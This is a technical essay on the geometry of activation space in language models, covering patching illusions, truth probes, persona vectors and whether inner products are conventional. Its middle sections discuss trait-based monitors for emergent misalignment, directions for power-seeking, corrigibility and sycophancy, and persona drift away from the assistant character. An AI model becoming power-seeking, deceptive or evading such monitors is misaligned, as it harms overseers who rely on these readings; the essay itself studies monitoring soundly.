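Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful patch may not show where a model stores a concept. Their simplest example is a network that turns the number x into the activation h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, so patching it from an input x′ changes the output to x′.

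Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect, although this direction doesn't include the third coordinate. The patch measures the difference between the inputs in h₁, which has no effect on the output. It adds part of that difference to h₂, which affects the output but is zero on every normal input. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In each test sentence, two people go somewhere and one of them, say John, gives something to the other, Mary. The model has to predict the recipient's name, which has appeared only once so far. They used DAS to search the hidden units of a feed-forward block for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Earlier work had assigned this block little role in the task. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas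 patching all the hidden units increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix sends to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

In the residual stream, by contrast, they found a direction they consider faithful to the model's computation. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model came to favour the wrong name. Patching the whole residual stream reduced the preference by 123.6%.

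Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same facts could also mean a block might contain two directions that both carry the concept but normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. They consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such a pair would occur in almost every feed-forward block between two components that exchange information. They also note that the labels are artificial in the small network, where rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction take the place of h₃. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

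Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. They would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", as quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). Later work raised related concerns. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that learned linear maps sometimes matched the expected outputs more often than the network itself got the task right, and suggested that the maps may learn the task. Grant and colleagues (2026) showed that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways.

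Tanyel and Ayvaz ask when patching a part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let g be the gradient of the output score. To first order, patching along d changes the score by (gᵀd)(dᵀΔ). The effects along the axes of any orthonormal basis add up to gᵀΔ, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions have a negative total effect. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

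$$\tfrac12\left(g^\top\Delta + |g|\,|\Delta|\right)$$

In their example, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and patching along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.21. If g is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the kind of illusion Makelov and colleagues described.

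DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS just before the output in fourteen models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a movie-review task, patching along the learned direction had about three times the effect of patching the whole activation. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation next to any learned effect, but acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether the excess is an illusion or latent structure.

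The size of the excess depends on the inner product as well, because patching along d uses an orthogonal projection. Under an inner product M, the largest effect becomes

$$\tfrac12\left(g^\top\Delta + \sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top M\Delta}\right)$$

For g = (1, 1), this is 1.62 with the M used above and exactly 1 if M has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1 whatever M is, so the excess can grow or vanish without any change to the network. For g = (0, 1), no inner product removes the excess, because the two square roots are always positive. Patching along some direction will then change the output even though patching the whole activation does nothing.

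## What changes for directions said to carry truth, character or values?

Researchers have published directions for truth, calmness, corrigibility and many other traits. Most of these directions start as a difference in means, Δμ, which needs no inner product. Researchers usually use an inner product afterwards, when they compare two directions, compute a score from one of them, or report how far a model has moved. So a single paper can contain some claims that hold under any inner product and others that hold only under the Euclidean one.

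### The truth direction and its corrected version

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They recorded the residual stream of three LLaMA-2 models at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Patching whole activations at this position had changed whether the model then called the statement true. Their truth direction is the difference in means, Δμ.

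They used two probes. For new kinds of statements, they took the dot product of the activation with Δμ. For held-out statements of the kind used in training, they used Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within each class, to reduce interference from other features whose directions overlap with the truth direction.

We can see how the two part in two dimensions. Let

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1/9\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

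The corrected array points along (1, 9), about 39 degrees from Δμ. The table also includes one of Sadeghi and Becker's intermediate probes, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, with λ set to the average variance per coordinate, here 5. The accuracies assume two equally common, normally distributed classes. The last column shows the effect of using the probe's own array as a steering vector. We scale this vector by Marks and Tegmark's rule, so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same probe output as the average true statement.

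| Probe | Points along | Angle from Δμ | Accuracy | Same array as a steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δμ | (1, 1) | 0° | 62% | (1.00, 1.00) |
| λ = 5 | (3, 7) | 22° | 67% | (0.52, 1.21) |
| Σ⁻¹Δμ | (1, 9) | 39° | 70% | (0.12, 1.10) |

The corrected probe is the most accurate, and Sadeghi and Becker note that no other score can separate such classes better. But as a steering vector it covers only 12% of the distance between the classes along the first coordinate. Steering with it will barely work if later layers read truth from that coordinate, but will work slightly better than steering with Δμ if they read it from the second. We can't determine from the covariance which coordinate the model uses, so finding out requires an experiment.

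The 39-degree angle between the steering vector (1, 1) and the probe (1/9, 1) is Euclidean. Under the inner product Σ⁻¹, the two vectors represent the same direction, one used for steering and the other for reading. Marks and Tegmark show that applying the corrected probe is equivalent to whitening both the activations and Δμ, then taking their ordinary dot product. They keep Δμ as the candidate truth direction and use the correction only to place the decision boundary.

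If r is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, the cosine between Δμ and Σ⁻¹Δμ can be as low as

$$\frac{2\sqrt r}{1+r}$$

For r = 9, this is a cosine of 0.6, or an angle of 53 degrees. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the two directions are strongly correlated, and studies one in place of the other. Real activations can be far from those conditions. The median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 between probes and their activation patterns, mentioned near the start, are only possible if r is at least 42 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and at least 74 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

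### Which one predicts and which one steers

Marks and Tegmark found that Δμ classified statements about as well as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models, but less well in the 7B model. They also compared steering with Δμ to steering with the logistic regression weights. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one.

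For directions derived from statements about cities, Δμ scored 0.77 in the 13B model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70B model, Δμ scored 0.58 and logistic regression 0.55, but logistic regression was better at turning true statements into false ones, scoring 0.99 to Δμ's 0.89. By the paper's count, Δμ did best in seven of eight conditions.

They didn't steer with Σ⁻¹Δμ, but they prove that logistic regression finds this direction when the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. The comparison with logistic regression is therefore an indirect test of the corrected direction. The test is weak because, as they point out, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction instead when the data are separable.

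Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, described near the start, directly tested the corrected directions. For truthfulness, a partly corrected probe predicted best, but Δμ was considerably better for steering. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the partly corrected probes also depend on how one estimates the covariance.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how well the two classes separate along Δμ, the logistic regression direction and the corrected direction, and found that separation along the first two was strongly correlated. It also reported that adding the steering vector to the negative examples lines them up with the positive ones along the classifier's direction. For the class means, this must happen with any probe w, because adding Δμ changes the reading by wᵀΔμ, which is exactly the gap between the two classes' mean readings. The alignment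 is therefore no evidence that the classifier and the steering vector capture the same thing.

Marks and Tegmark also compared truth directions from different sets of statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for statements about cities and the one for their negations were opposite in early layers, roughly orthogonal in the middle and aligned later. The orthogonality in the middle layers depends on the metric, as it does for any two distinct directions.

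Their transfer results don't have this problem, because they measure how accurately fixed probes classify new activations, which doesn't involve angles. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers judged Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

### Cosines between character traits

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the same method to character. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their pipeline needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It produces two contrasting groups of activations, and the difference between their means is the trait's persona vector. Subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced, and measuring activations along it is a way to monitor the trait.

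Later papers treat the angles between trait vectors as findings about the model. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) computed directions for the Big Five personality traits. Extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.682, agreeableness and neuroticism −0.554, and conscientiousness and extraversion 0.036. The paper concludes that the traits are neither orthogonal nor independent. *PERSONA* (2026) reports cosines of 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", and attributes them to stereotypes the model learned from its training text.

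Both papers use the ordinary cosine. In the residual stream, the cosine under Σ⁻¹ is equally well defined, and it can be very different.

To see how different, take two trait vectors a and b of length 1 with cosine c. Their sum and difference are orthogonal, with squared lengths 2(1 + c) and 2(1 − c), and the dot product of a and b is a quarter of the gap between these two numbers. Suppose the activations vary independently along the sum and the difference, with r times as much variance along the sum. Measuring with Σ⁻¹ divides the first squared length by r relative to the second, so a and b become orthogonal when

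$$r = \frac{1+c}{1-c}$$

This ratio is 7.0 for calm and dependable and 5.3 for extraversion and openness. Both values are small compared with the 42 and 74 above, but those earlier figures don't measure how much activations vary along any particular pair of traits.

We would also expect a high ratio if calm and dependable characters tend to appear together in the texts used to estimate Σ. The activations would then vary a lot along the sum of the two vectors and little along their difference. The Euclidean cosine could still be high, while weighting by Σ⁻¹ would discount this shared variation. So whether the model "associates" calmness with dependability may depend on whether we count co-occurrence as association.

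The choice can also affect what a model does. To reduce overlap, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* makes two trait vectors orthogonal before steering if their cosine exceeds 0.5. In the running example, this would introduce a side effect. The steering vector for gender is (1, −1), and the one for switching from French to English is (0, −1). Their cosine is 0.71, yet steering with either one leaves the other concept's log-odds unchanged. If we make the gender vector orthogonal to the language vector, it becomes (1, 0). Steering with it then raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" as much as those of "queen" against "king", so it changes language as well as gender.

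### Trait scores read by projection

A trait score is usually the dot product of an activation with a trait vector. This uses a steering vector as a probe, and the sign of the result can depend on the choice of inner product. Suppose Δμ = (1, 1) is a steering vector for honesty, Σ is the covariance from before, and fine-tuning moves the model's average activation by (3, −1), which is one standard deviation up on the first coordinate and one down on the second. The honesty score rises by 3 − 1 = 2 under the Euclidean inner product but falls by 0.67 under the one defined by Σ⁻¹.

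Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used such scores to detect emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They built directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the model system prompts that described or contradicted the trait, took the difference between the mean residual-stream activations for the two sets of prompts, and rescaled it to length 1. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model at regular checkpoints and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

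They then trained a random forest to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven changes. They called a checkpoint dangerous if this share exceeded 6%. The table gives results for 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from datasets kept out of the forest's training.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | 4 | 5 |
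| One persona vector for "evil" (with a linear model) | 8 | 64 |
| Main axis of the seven scores | 41 | 12 |

With seven random directions the forest missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with seven style directions, such as humour and formality, 36.9%.

The monitor's accuracy doesn't depend on the metric, even though Nghiem and colleagues used one to build it. Once the seven arrays are fixed as probes, they give the same readings in any coordinates. But the claim that the first reading measures honesty and the fourth power-seeking does depend on the metric. Nghiem and colleagues caution against treating the seven scores as separate behavioural probes. The ranking of the traits by importance was almost unrelated between models, with a median rank correlation of 0.04.

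They also report that a single axis, running mainly from helpful and harmless to power-seeking, explains 78.6% of the variance in how the seven scores changed. If every fine-tuning run moved the activations along exactly the same line, that would be true under any metric, but the percentage depends on the metric. For example, doubling the scale of one coordinate can turn an 80–20 split of the variance into 50–50.

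Sadeghi and Becker in effect repeated such an analysis for truth with other inner products, by varying λ. Nobody seems to have done this in full for traits, though Nghiem and colleagues came close. Their trait directions overlap, with cosines from −0.20 to −0.45 between the desirable and undesirable traits, and this overlap could have exaggerated the main axis. They therefore whitened the scores using the matrix of dot products between the seven directions. The main axis still explained 67.2–98.3% of the variance, depending on the model.

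This check removes the effect of using slanted axes but keeps the Euclidean metric. It is equivalent to choosing perpendicular axes within the space the seven directions span, where perpendicular means having a dot product of zero. Repeating the analysis with Σ⁻¹ would mean recomputing both the dot products and the scores.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's usual assistant character relates to other characters it can play. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the residual stream over the responses to get a vector for each role. Between 4 and 19 principal components explained 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The first component ran from fantastical characters to ones like "reviewer" and "consultant", and the default assistant was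 near the reviewer and consultant end.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the role vectors. At the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the first principal component, and the two worked equally well for the paper's interventions. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means because another model's first component might not correspond to the assistant. A difference in means can also be computed without an inner product, unlike a principal component.

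Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities fully. Limiting how far activations could move along the axis reduced harmful or bizarre responses without lowering the models' capabilities. This limit relies on the Euclidean metric because it uses the same array to measure the activation and to correct it. Another metric would give a different intervention, which might work better or worse, but it wouldn't change the observed effect of this one on behaviour.

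### Orthogonal directions that aren't independent

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that intervening on one direction can affect what an orthogonal one does. Orthogonality therefore doesn't guarantee that changing one trait leaves another alone, though researchers often take it as a sign of such independence. The paper proposes a stricter notion, representational independence, which depends on how the directions respond to interventions.

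A small example shows why an angle can't settle the matter. Suppose one layer has the activation (a, b), and the next block turns it into

$$(a,\; b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a))$$

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal at the first layer. But adding 2 to a also raises the second coordinate by 2 at the next layer if a starts at 0, and leaves it unchanged if a starts at −3. The interaction depends on the block and the starting activation, while the angle depends on neither. Conversely, the gender and language vectors above overlap in the Euclidean metric but don't interfere.

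One can test independence directly by steering with both vectors and measuring both traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of persona vectors for 32 traits, classifies a pair as constructive if both traits stay strong in combination, dominant if one suppresses the other, and destructive if both become weaker. These labels depend on the steering strengths, but assigning them doesn't require computing an angle between the vectors. The audit recommends using geometric features of the vectors, which gave rank correlations of about 0.58–0.61, only to confirm a screen based on the model's responses.

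The table below sorts the claims in this section. A claim marked "no" in the middle column may still be true, but it needs a reason for the metric it uses.

| Claim | Holds under any metric? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A truth probe works on new kinds of statements | Yes | The probe is fixed |
| Adding a given persona vector changes behaviour | Yes | So is the displacement |
| Seven given readings predict misaligned answers | Yes | They are fixed probes |
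| Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.751 | No | It is an angle |
| Honesty rose during fine-tuning, by projection on its vector | No | The vector has to become a probe |
| One axis explains 78.6% of the change | No | The share of variance depends on scale |
| Two traits are orthogonal, therefore independent | No | The conclusion can fail even if the metric is right |

### A direction for a value and a value the model holds

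None of the claims marked "yes" shows that a model holds the value the direction is named after, partly because of how researchers obtain the vectors. Nghiem and colleagues' power-seeking direction contrasts prompts that tell the model to maximise its influence with prompts that tell it to welcome oversight. They record the activation at the end of the input, before the model has answered, so the vector may represent what the prompt asks for. A model needs some such representation to play a power-seeking character or recognise one in a story, whatever it would do by default. Lu and colleagues also found vectors for characters such as ghosts and leviathans.

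The truth direction is similarly limited, because Marks and Tegmark study whether a statement is factually true and explicitly leave out deception. A model could represent a statement as false and assert it anyway, so a direction for truth isn't a direction for honesty. Even successful steering may not show that a vector represents truth. A vector they built from likely and unlikely pieces of nonfactual text classified truth poorly, yet it scored 0.70 at making the 13B model treat false statements as true, close to the 0.77 for the vector built from statements about cities. They suggest this is because truth and probability were highly correlated in the test statements (r = 0.95).

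Movement along a value direction is also ambiguous, because harmless training can cause it too. In the LLaMA and Gemma models, Nghiem and colleagues found that training on school mathematics moved the seven scores in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. They also trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In LLaMA, the harmless answers produced 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones. Across the four models, however, at most 0.46% of responses were misaligned after the harmless training, compared with 7.4–26.4% after the dangerous training.

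A direction that predicts behaviour needn't control it either. Nghiem and colleagues chose a layer by steering each model with the seven directions and having another model judge whether the traits changed as intended. A score of 0.5 means successes and reversals balance. Mistral scored 0.521 (confidence interval 0.473 to 0.568), so its directions had no clear effect on the traits on average.

Evidence that a model holds a value has to come mainly from what it chooses when it hasn't been prompted to display that value, and from whether those choices persist when circumstances change. A direction can add to this evidence if changing the activation along it changes the choices while leaving the model able to describe the value and recognise it in others. If the model loses those abilities, the intervention may have damaged its understanding of the value rather than its commitment to it. The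 range of circumstances also matters. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature.

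## Does fixing an inner product remove the arbitrariness or move it?

Two analysts who disagree about whether a model's caution overlaps with its honesty could agree on an inner product and calculate the angle. But they would first need a reason to use that inner product, and each proposal depends on an earlier choice:

| Source of the inner product | What the analysts have to choose first |
|---|---|
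| Causally separable concepts | The concepts, the weight of each word, and the scale D |
| Output probabilities | Which outputs count as different, and which contexts to average over |
| Covariance of activations | The texts |
| Weight decay | How to measure the size of the weights |

One can therefore object that these proposals only move the arbitrary choice from the inner product to a premise. For example, weighting words uniformly and weighting them by frequency each give a unique inner product, but the two inner products differ. Whether the proposals reduce the arbitrariness depends on how much freedom the premise leaves and whether there are independent reasons to accept it.

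### Any independent directions can be made orthogonal

The objection is strongest when someone fits the inner product to the directions they want to compare. Let g₁, …, g_k be linearly independent directions in a d-dimensional space. Add more vectors until there are d of them and they form a basis, and let G be the matrix that has them as its columns. G is invertible, so we can set

$$M = (GG^\top)^{-1}$$

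This matrix is symmetric. It is also positive definite, because xᵀMx is the squared Euclidean length of G⁻¹x. And it makes all the directions orthogonal, with length 1:

$$G^\top M G = G^\top G^{-\top}G^{-1}G = I$$

We can produce other angles just as easily. If K is a positive definite matrix of the cosines we want, then M = G⁻ᵀKG⁻¹ gives GᵀMG = K. So we can give linearly independent directions for honesty, caution and helpfulness pairwise cosines of 0, or of 0.9, without changing the model. Orthogonality under an inner product fitted to these directions is therefore no evidence about them.

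An inner product can be chosen to make any set of directions mutually orthogonal unless they are linearly dependent. For example, if all three steps use the same words, the step from French to German plus the step from German to Spanish equals the step from French to Spanish. No inner product can make all three orthogonal, because if the first two are orthogonal, the third has a positive inner product with each of them.

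We also learn little about new concepts from a fitted inner product. If we have made 27 independent directions orthogonal and then find a 28th that is independent of them, we can still choose M to keep the 27 orthogonal and give the new direction any cosine strictly between −1 and 1 with any one of them.

### What a rule fixed in advance adds

Park and colleagues calculated their inner product, Cov(γ)⁻¹, from the vocabulary, without using their list of 27 concepts. A separable pair of concepts could therefore have turned out to be far from orthogonal, so the 351 pairs can test the inner product, though they are far too few to determine its 8,390,656 free entries for LLaMA-2. The test is weaker than it looks, because whitening makes most unrelated directions nearly orthogonal anyway.

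Some separable concepts still overlapped, such as capitalisation and English-to-French, which are separable by the definition because "king", "King", "roi" and "Roi" are all possible words. Analysts could respond by changing the inner product, the word pairs or the judgement that the concepts are separable. Park and colleagues kept the inner product and pointed to differences in capitalisation rules between languages. Analysts could test this explanation by choosing word pairs with matching capitalisation. If they excused every failure without such a test, fixing the inner product in advance would gain them nothing.

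A fixed rule also leaves an analyst less room to choose the answer. Cov(γ)⁻¹ replaces millions of adjustable numbers with one formula, but the formula still needs a weight for each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. In the earlier four-word example, putting almost all the weight on "king" and "reine" brings the cosine between u (gender) and v (language) close to −1, while putting it on "queen" and "roi" brings it close to 1. Analysts who can set the weights freely can therefore get almost any cosine between −1 and 1. The rule limits their choice only if they take the weights from a source that they would also use for other concepts and models. For example, if the only candidates are uniform weights and word frequencies, there are just two answers, and analysts can report both.

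Sometimes a conclusion holds under every candidate inner product, so we don't need to choose one. In the same example, the cosine between the gender step and the step from "queen" to "roi" is negative under every causal inner product, although its exact value could lie anywhere between −1 and 0, depending on D.

The same approach can work for character traits. The vectors for "calm" and "dependable" had a Euclidean cosine of c = 0.751. In the earlier setup, where activations vary independently along the sum and difference of the two vectors, with r times as much variance along the sum, the cosine under the inverse covariance is

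$$\frac{(1+c)-r(1-c)}{(1+c)+r(1-c)}$$

This is 0.40 for r = 3 and 0.17 for r = 5. If an analyst could show that r is at most 5, they could conclude that the vectors overlap positively under both inner products, but not how much they overlap.

### Can values vary independently?

The causal inner product requires concepts that can vary freely, which is easy to accept for gender and language. Park and colleagues also assume that the output determines a concept's value, as "king" does for gender. A single word doesn't determine honesty this way, because "yes" can be an honest answer to one question and a dishonest answer to another.

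We could extend the definition to whole responses in a given situation. Suppose a user who overslept and missed work asks a model to write a note to their employer. The model could respond in four ways:

| | Unhelpful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | It openly declines to write the note | It writes a tactful note admitting the truth |
| Dishonest | It writes an implausible note about an illness | It writes a convincing note about an illness |

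All four combinations are possible if "helpful" means doing what the user wants. If it means serving everyone affected, including the employer, the convincing lie isn't helpful, and there may be no response that fits the last cell. So whether honesty and helpfulness are separable depends on how we define helpfulness.

The choice of responses used to compute the inner product can change the angle between feature directions. Suppose each response's vector is a shared starting vector, plus g₁ if the response is honest and g₂ if it is helpful. There are four kinds of response, since each can be honest or not and helpful or not. If we weight all four equally and use the inverse of their covariance as the inner product, g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal. If we leave out the helpful lie and recompute the inner product with equal weights on the other three, the cosine between the same two vectors is −0.5.

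Some values exclude each other more directly. A model that welcomes every correction from its overseers can't also resist every loss of influence, much as a word can't be both French and Russian. Corrigibility and power-seeking, defined this way, are not separable, so the causal condition doesn't require any particular angle between them, even though safety researchers would especially like to compare the two.

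Goals and beliefs raise another difficulty. Imagine a robot that wants either coffee or tea and has to choose between two doors. It believes that the coffee is behind one door and the tea behind the other:

| | Believes the coffee is on the left | Believes the coffee is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee | Goes left | Goes right |
| Wants tea | Goes right | Goes left |

All four combinations of goal and belief are possible, so the robot's goal can vary freely with respect to its belief. But we can't infer either from the door it chooses, because a robot that goes left may want coffee or tea. Changing the goal from tea to coffee makes "left" more likely under one belief and less likely under the other, so no single vector added to the final activation can produce the right change in both cases.

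An earlier layer could still represent the goal and the belief along two separate directions that later layers combine. But the theorems about the causal inner product don't cover that layer. To learn the goal from behaviour, we would have to observe choices under different beliefs.

### Geometry as a convention

Philosophers of physics have long debated a similar question about space. Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* that the axioms of geometry are conventions. He described a dictionary that translates each term of Lobachevsky's non-Euclidean geometry into ordinary geometry, with "line" becoming a certain kind of circle, so that every theorem of the first becomes a theorem of the second. He wrote that asking which geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true. In his view, experiments can make one geometry more convenient, but not more true. He added in the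 preface that such conventions are "not arbitrary".

A change of basis works like Poincaré's dictionary, which translates between two descriptions of the same geometry. Angles under M are ordinary angles after the coordinate change A, so an analyst who uses M and one who applies A and then uses the dot product calculate the same angles.

Reichenbach (1957), in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, shows more precisely what a convention has to settle. He imagines people living on a glass surface that is flat except for a hemispherical hump in the middle, and other people living on a flat plane below it. Light from above casts shadows of everything on the glass onto the plane. A mysterious force changes the length of the measuring rods on the plane so that each rod always matches the shadow of a rod on the glass. The people on the plane therefore get the same measurements as the people on the glass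 and conclude that their surface has a hump.

They could detect the force if it were heat, because heat expands copper and wood by different amounts and rods of the two materials would give different geometries. Reichenbach calls such forces differential. A universal force affects all materials in the same way and no wall can keep it out, so they couldn't detect it directly. He concludes that the question about the surface's real shape is incomplete without a "coordinative definition", which links a concept such as equal length to a physical object such as a rod. This link is arbitrary, but once it is in place, measurements can show whether further claims are true.

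An inner product serves as a coordinative definition for activations. Transforming the final activations and compensating in the unembedding vectors changes no output, so it resembles a universal force. In the residual stream, RMSNorm is more like a second kind of rod, because it makes every transformation detectable except rotations and overall rescalings.

How much of the geometry is conventional therefore depends on the architecture and where in it we read the activations. In physics, it similarly depends on the theory. Weatherall and Manchak show in *The Geometry of Conventionality* that, if "force" is understood in the standard way, one can compensate for adopting a different geometry by adding a force field in Newtonian gravitation but not in relativity theory.

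The comparison with physical space also fails in another way. *'Geometrization of Physics' Vs. 'Physicalization of Geometry'* (Giovanelli) reports Reichenbach's view that, in general relativity, gravity defines a single geometry because it affects all measuring instruments alike. A transformer has no such single measure of length. RMSNorm uses the Euclidean length of an activation, but measuring a displacement by how much it changes the next-word probabilities gives a different length, often almost zero.

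The people on Reichenbach's plane also have no one who can look at their surface from outside, whereas researchers with full access to a model can see all its weights and run it on any text they like. If these researchers still can't tell whether two directions are orthogonal, a lack of data may not be the reason.

A network's outputs can also give us a reason to prefer one inner product. For instance, researchers steered verb endings with fewer side effects when they used an inner product based on output probabilities instead of the Euclidean one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, Reichenbach held that we can determine the proper geometry by observation once we test a whole package of assumptions together, and that this geometry turned out to be non-Euclidean. Poincaré had expected Euclidean geometry to remain the most convenient. Simplicity is likewise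 a weak reason to keep the Euclidean inner product where another works better in experiments.

### Which statements survive a change of units

Measurement theory gives a test for individual statements. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) calls a numerical statement empirically meaningful only if its truth doesn't change under the permissible transformations of the numbers. For example, "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in any unit, whereas "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" is neither true nor false until we choose a unit.

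The operations we can perform on objects determine which transformations are permissible. We can compare two masses and combine them, which leaves only the unit free. If a test can only rank people, any relabelling of the scores that keeps their order is permissible. Suppes considers the hypothesis that a higher ratio of test score to age goes with a higher IQ. Suppose a seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child has the higher ratio, 0.58 to 0.43. Relabelling the 3 as a 6 keeps the order of the scores but gives the younger child the higher ratio, 0.86 to 0.58, so the hypothesis is not meaningful for such a test.

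Yao and colleagues apply essentially the same test to activations. The ratio of two displacements along the same line corresponds to the ratio of two masses. If fine-tuning moved an activation by s in the first week and by 3s in the second, the activation moved three times as far in the second week under every inner product. But saying that it moved further toward honesty than toward caution compares lengths along different lines, which requires an inner product.

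Suppes notes that probabilities, unlike masses, have no arbitrary unit. A length based on the KL divergence between output probabilities therefore doesn't need one either.

Dzhafarov points out in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, Dimensional Analysis* that any unambiguous statement that fails the test can be reworded to pass by stating the constants that depend on how we measure. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶ kilograms" is meaningful because it names the unit. Similarly, "these vectors have a cosine of 0.4 under the inverse covariance of activations on this set of texts" is true in any coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the vectors.

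Naming the inner product completes the claim, so others can check and criticise it, but it doesn't make the claim important. An analyst could name an inner product fitted to make honesty and caution orthogonal. The resulting statement would be meaningful, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

### Is there a fact about where a value is?

What this implies about values depends on which of three situations we are in, and different situations may apply to different questions about the same model.

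**One inner product may be right, but we don't know which.** If so, whether caution is partly honesty would have a definite answer, and some published cosines would be wrong. To test this, researchers would need cases where the candidate inner products give different results. For example, they could use each candidate to remove the honesty component from a caution vector, then test which of the resulting vectors still makes the model cautious without affecting its honesty. One success would show only that an inner product suits this task. The case for a single right answer would be much stronger if the same inner product also did best at other tasks, such as predicting the side effects of fine-tuning, and did so in separately trained models, but nobody has shown this yet.

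**Different inner products are right for different purposes.** An inner product based on the next word measures how much a displacement changes the model's next-word prediction, while the inverse covariance measures how unusual the displacement is among the activations for some set of texts. There would then be facts about how honesty and caution are related, but only relative to a purpose. A displacement could be small under one inner product and large under another, so someone monitoring a model for dangerous changes couldn't rely on an inner product chosen to limit side effects on the next word. Current evidence fits this situation best, because the candidate inner products measure different kinds of quantities.

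In some cases, there is no reason to choose one inner product over another. This is true of the angle between two attention keys, if we look only at what the model computes. It may also be true of corrigibility and power-seeking, if they aren't separable and no other purpose gives us a reason to choose an inner product. There would then be no fact about whether the two directions overlap, so it would be wrong to call them either entangled or separate. Suppes describes the same situation for mass. Without a unit, neither "the mass is 4" nor its denial is meaningful, although "the mass is 4 or it isn't" is always true.

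Even then, there could be a fact about whether the model represents honesty. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables the system to behave reliably in ways related to the feature.
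- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

None of these conditions requires an inner product. The information that activations carry about honesty, for example, stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. The other conditions concern what the system does with that information.

But a model can represent honesty without being committed to it. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto helps a person reach their destination if they read it correctly and makes them fail just as reliably if they hold it upside down. Similarly, a model could use the same representation of what is honest to tell the truth or to deceive. Yetman's conditions cover only belief-like representations, which are meant to fit the world, not goal-like ones, which guide a system to change it. A value is closer to a goal, so to locate a model's value we would also need an account of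 what makes a state goal-like, which choosing an inner product doesn't provide.
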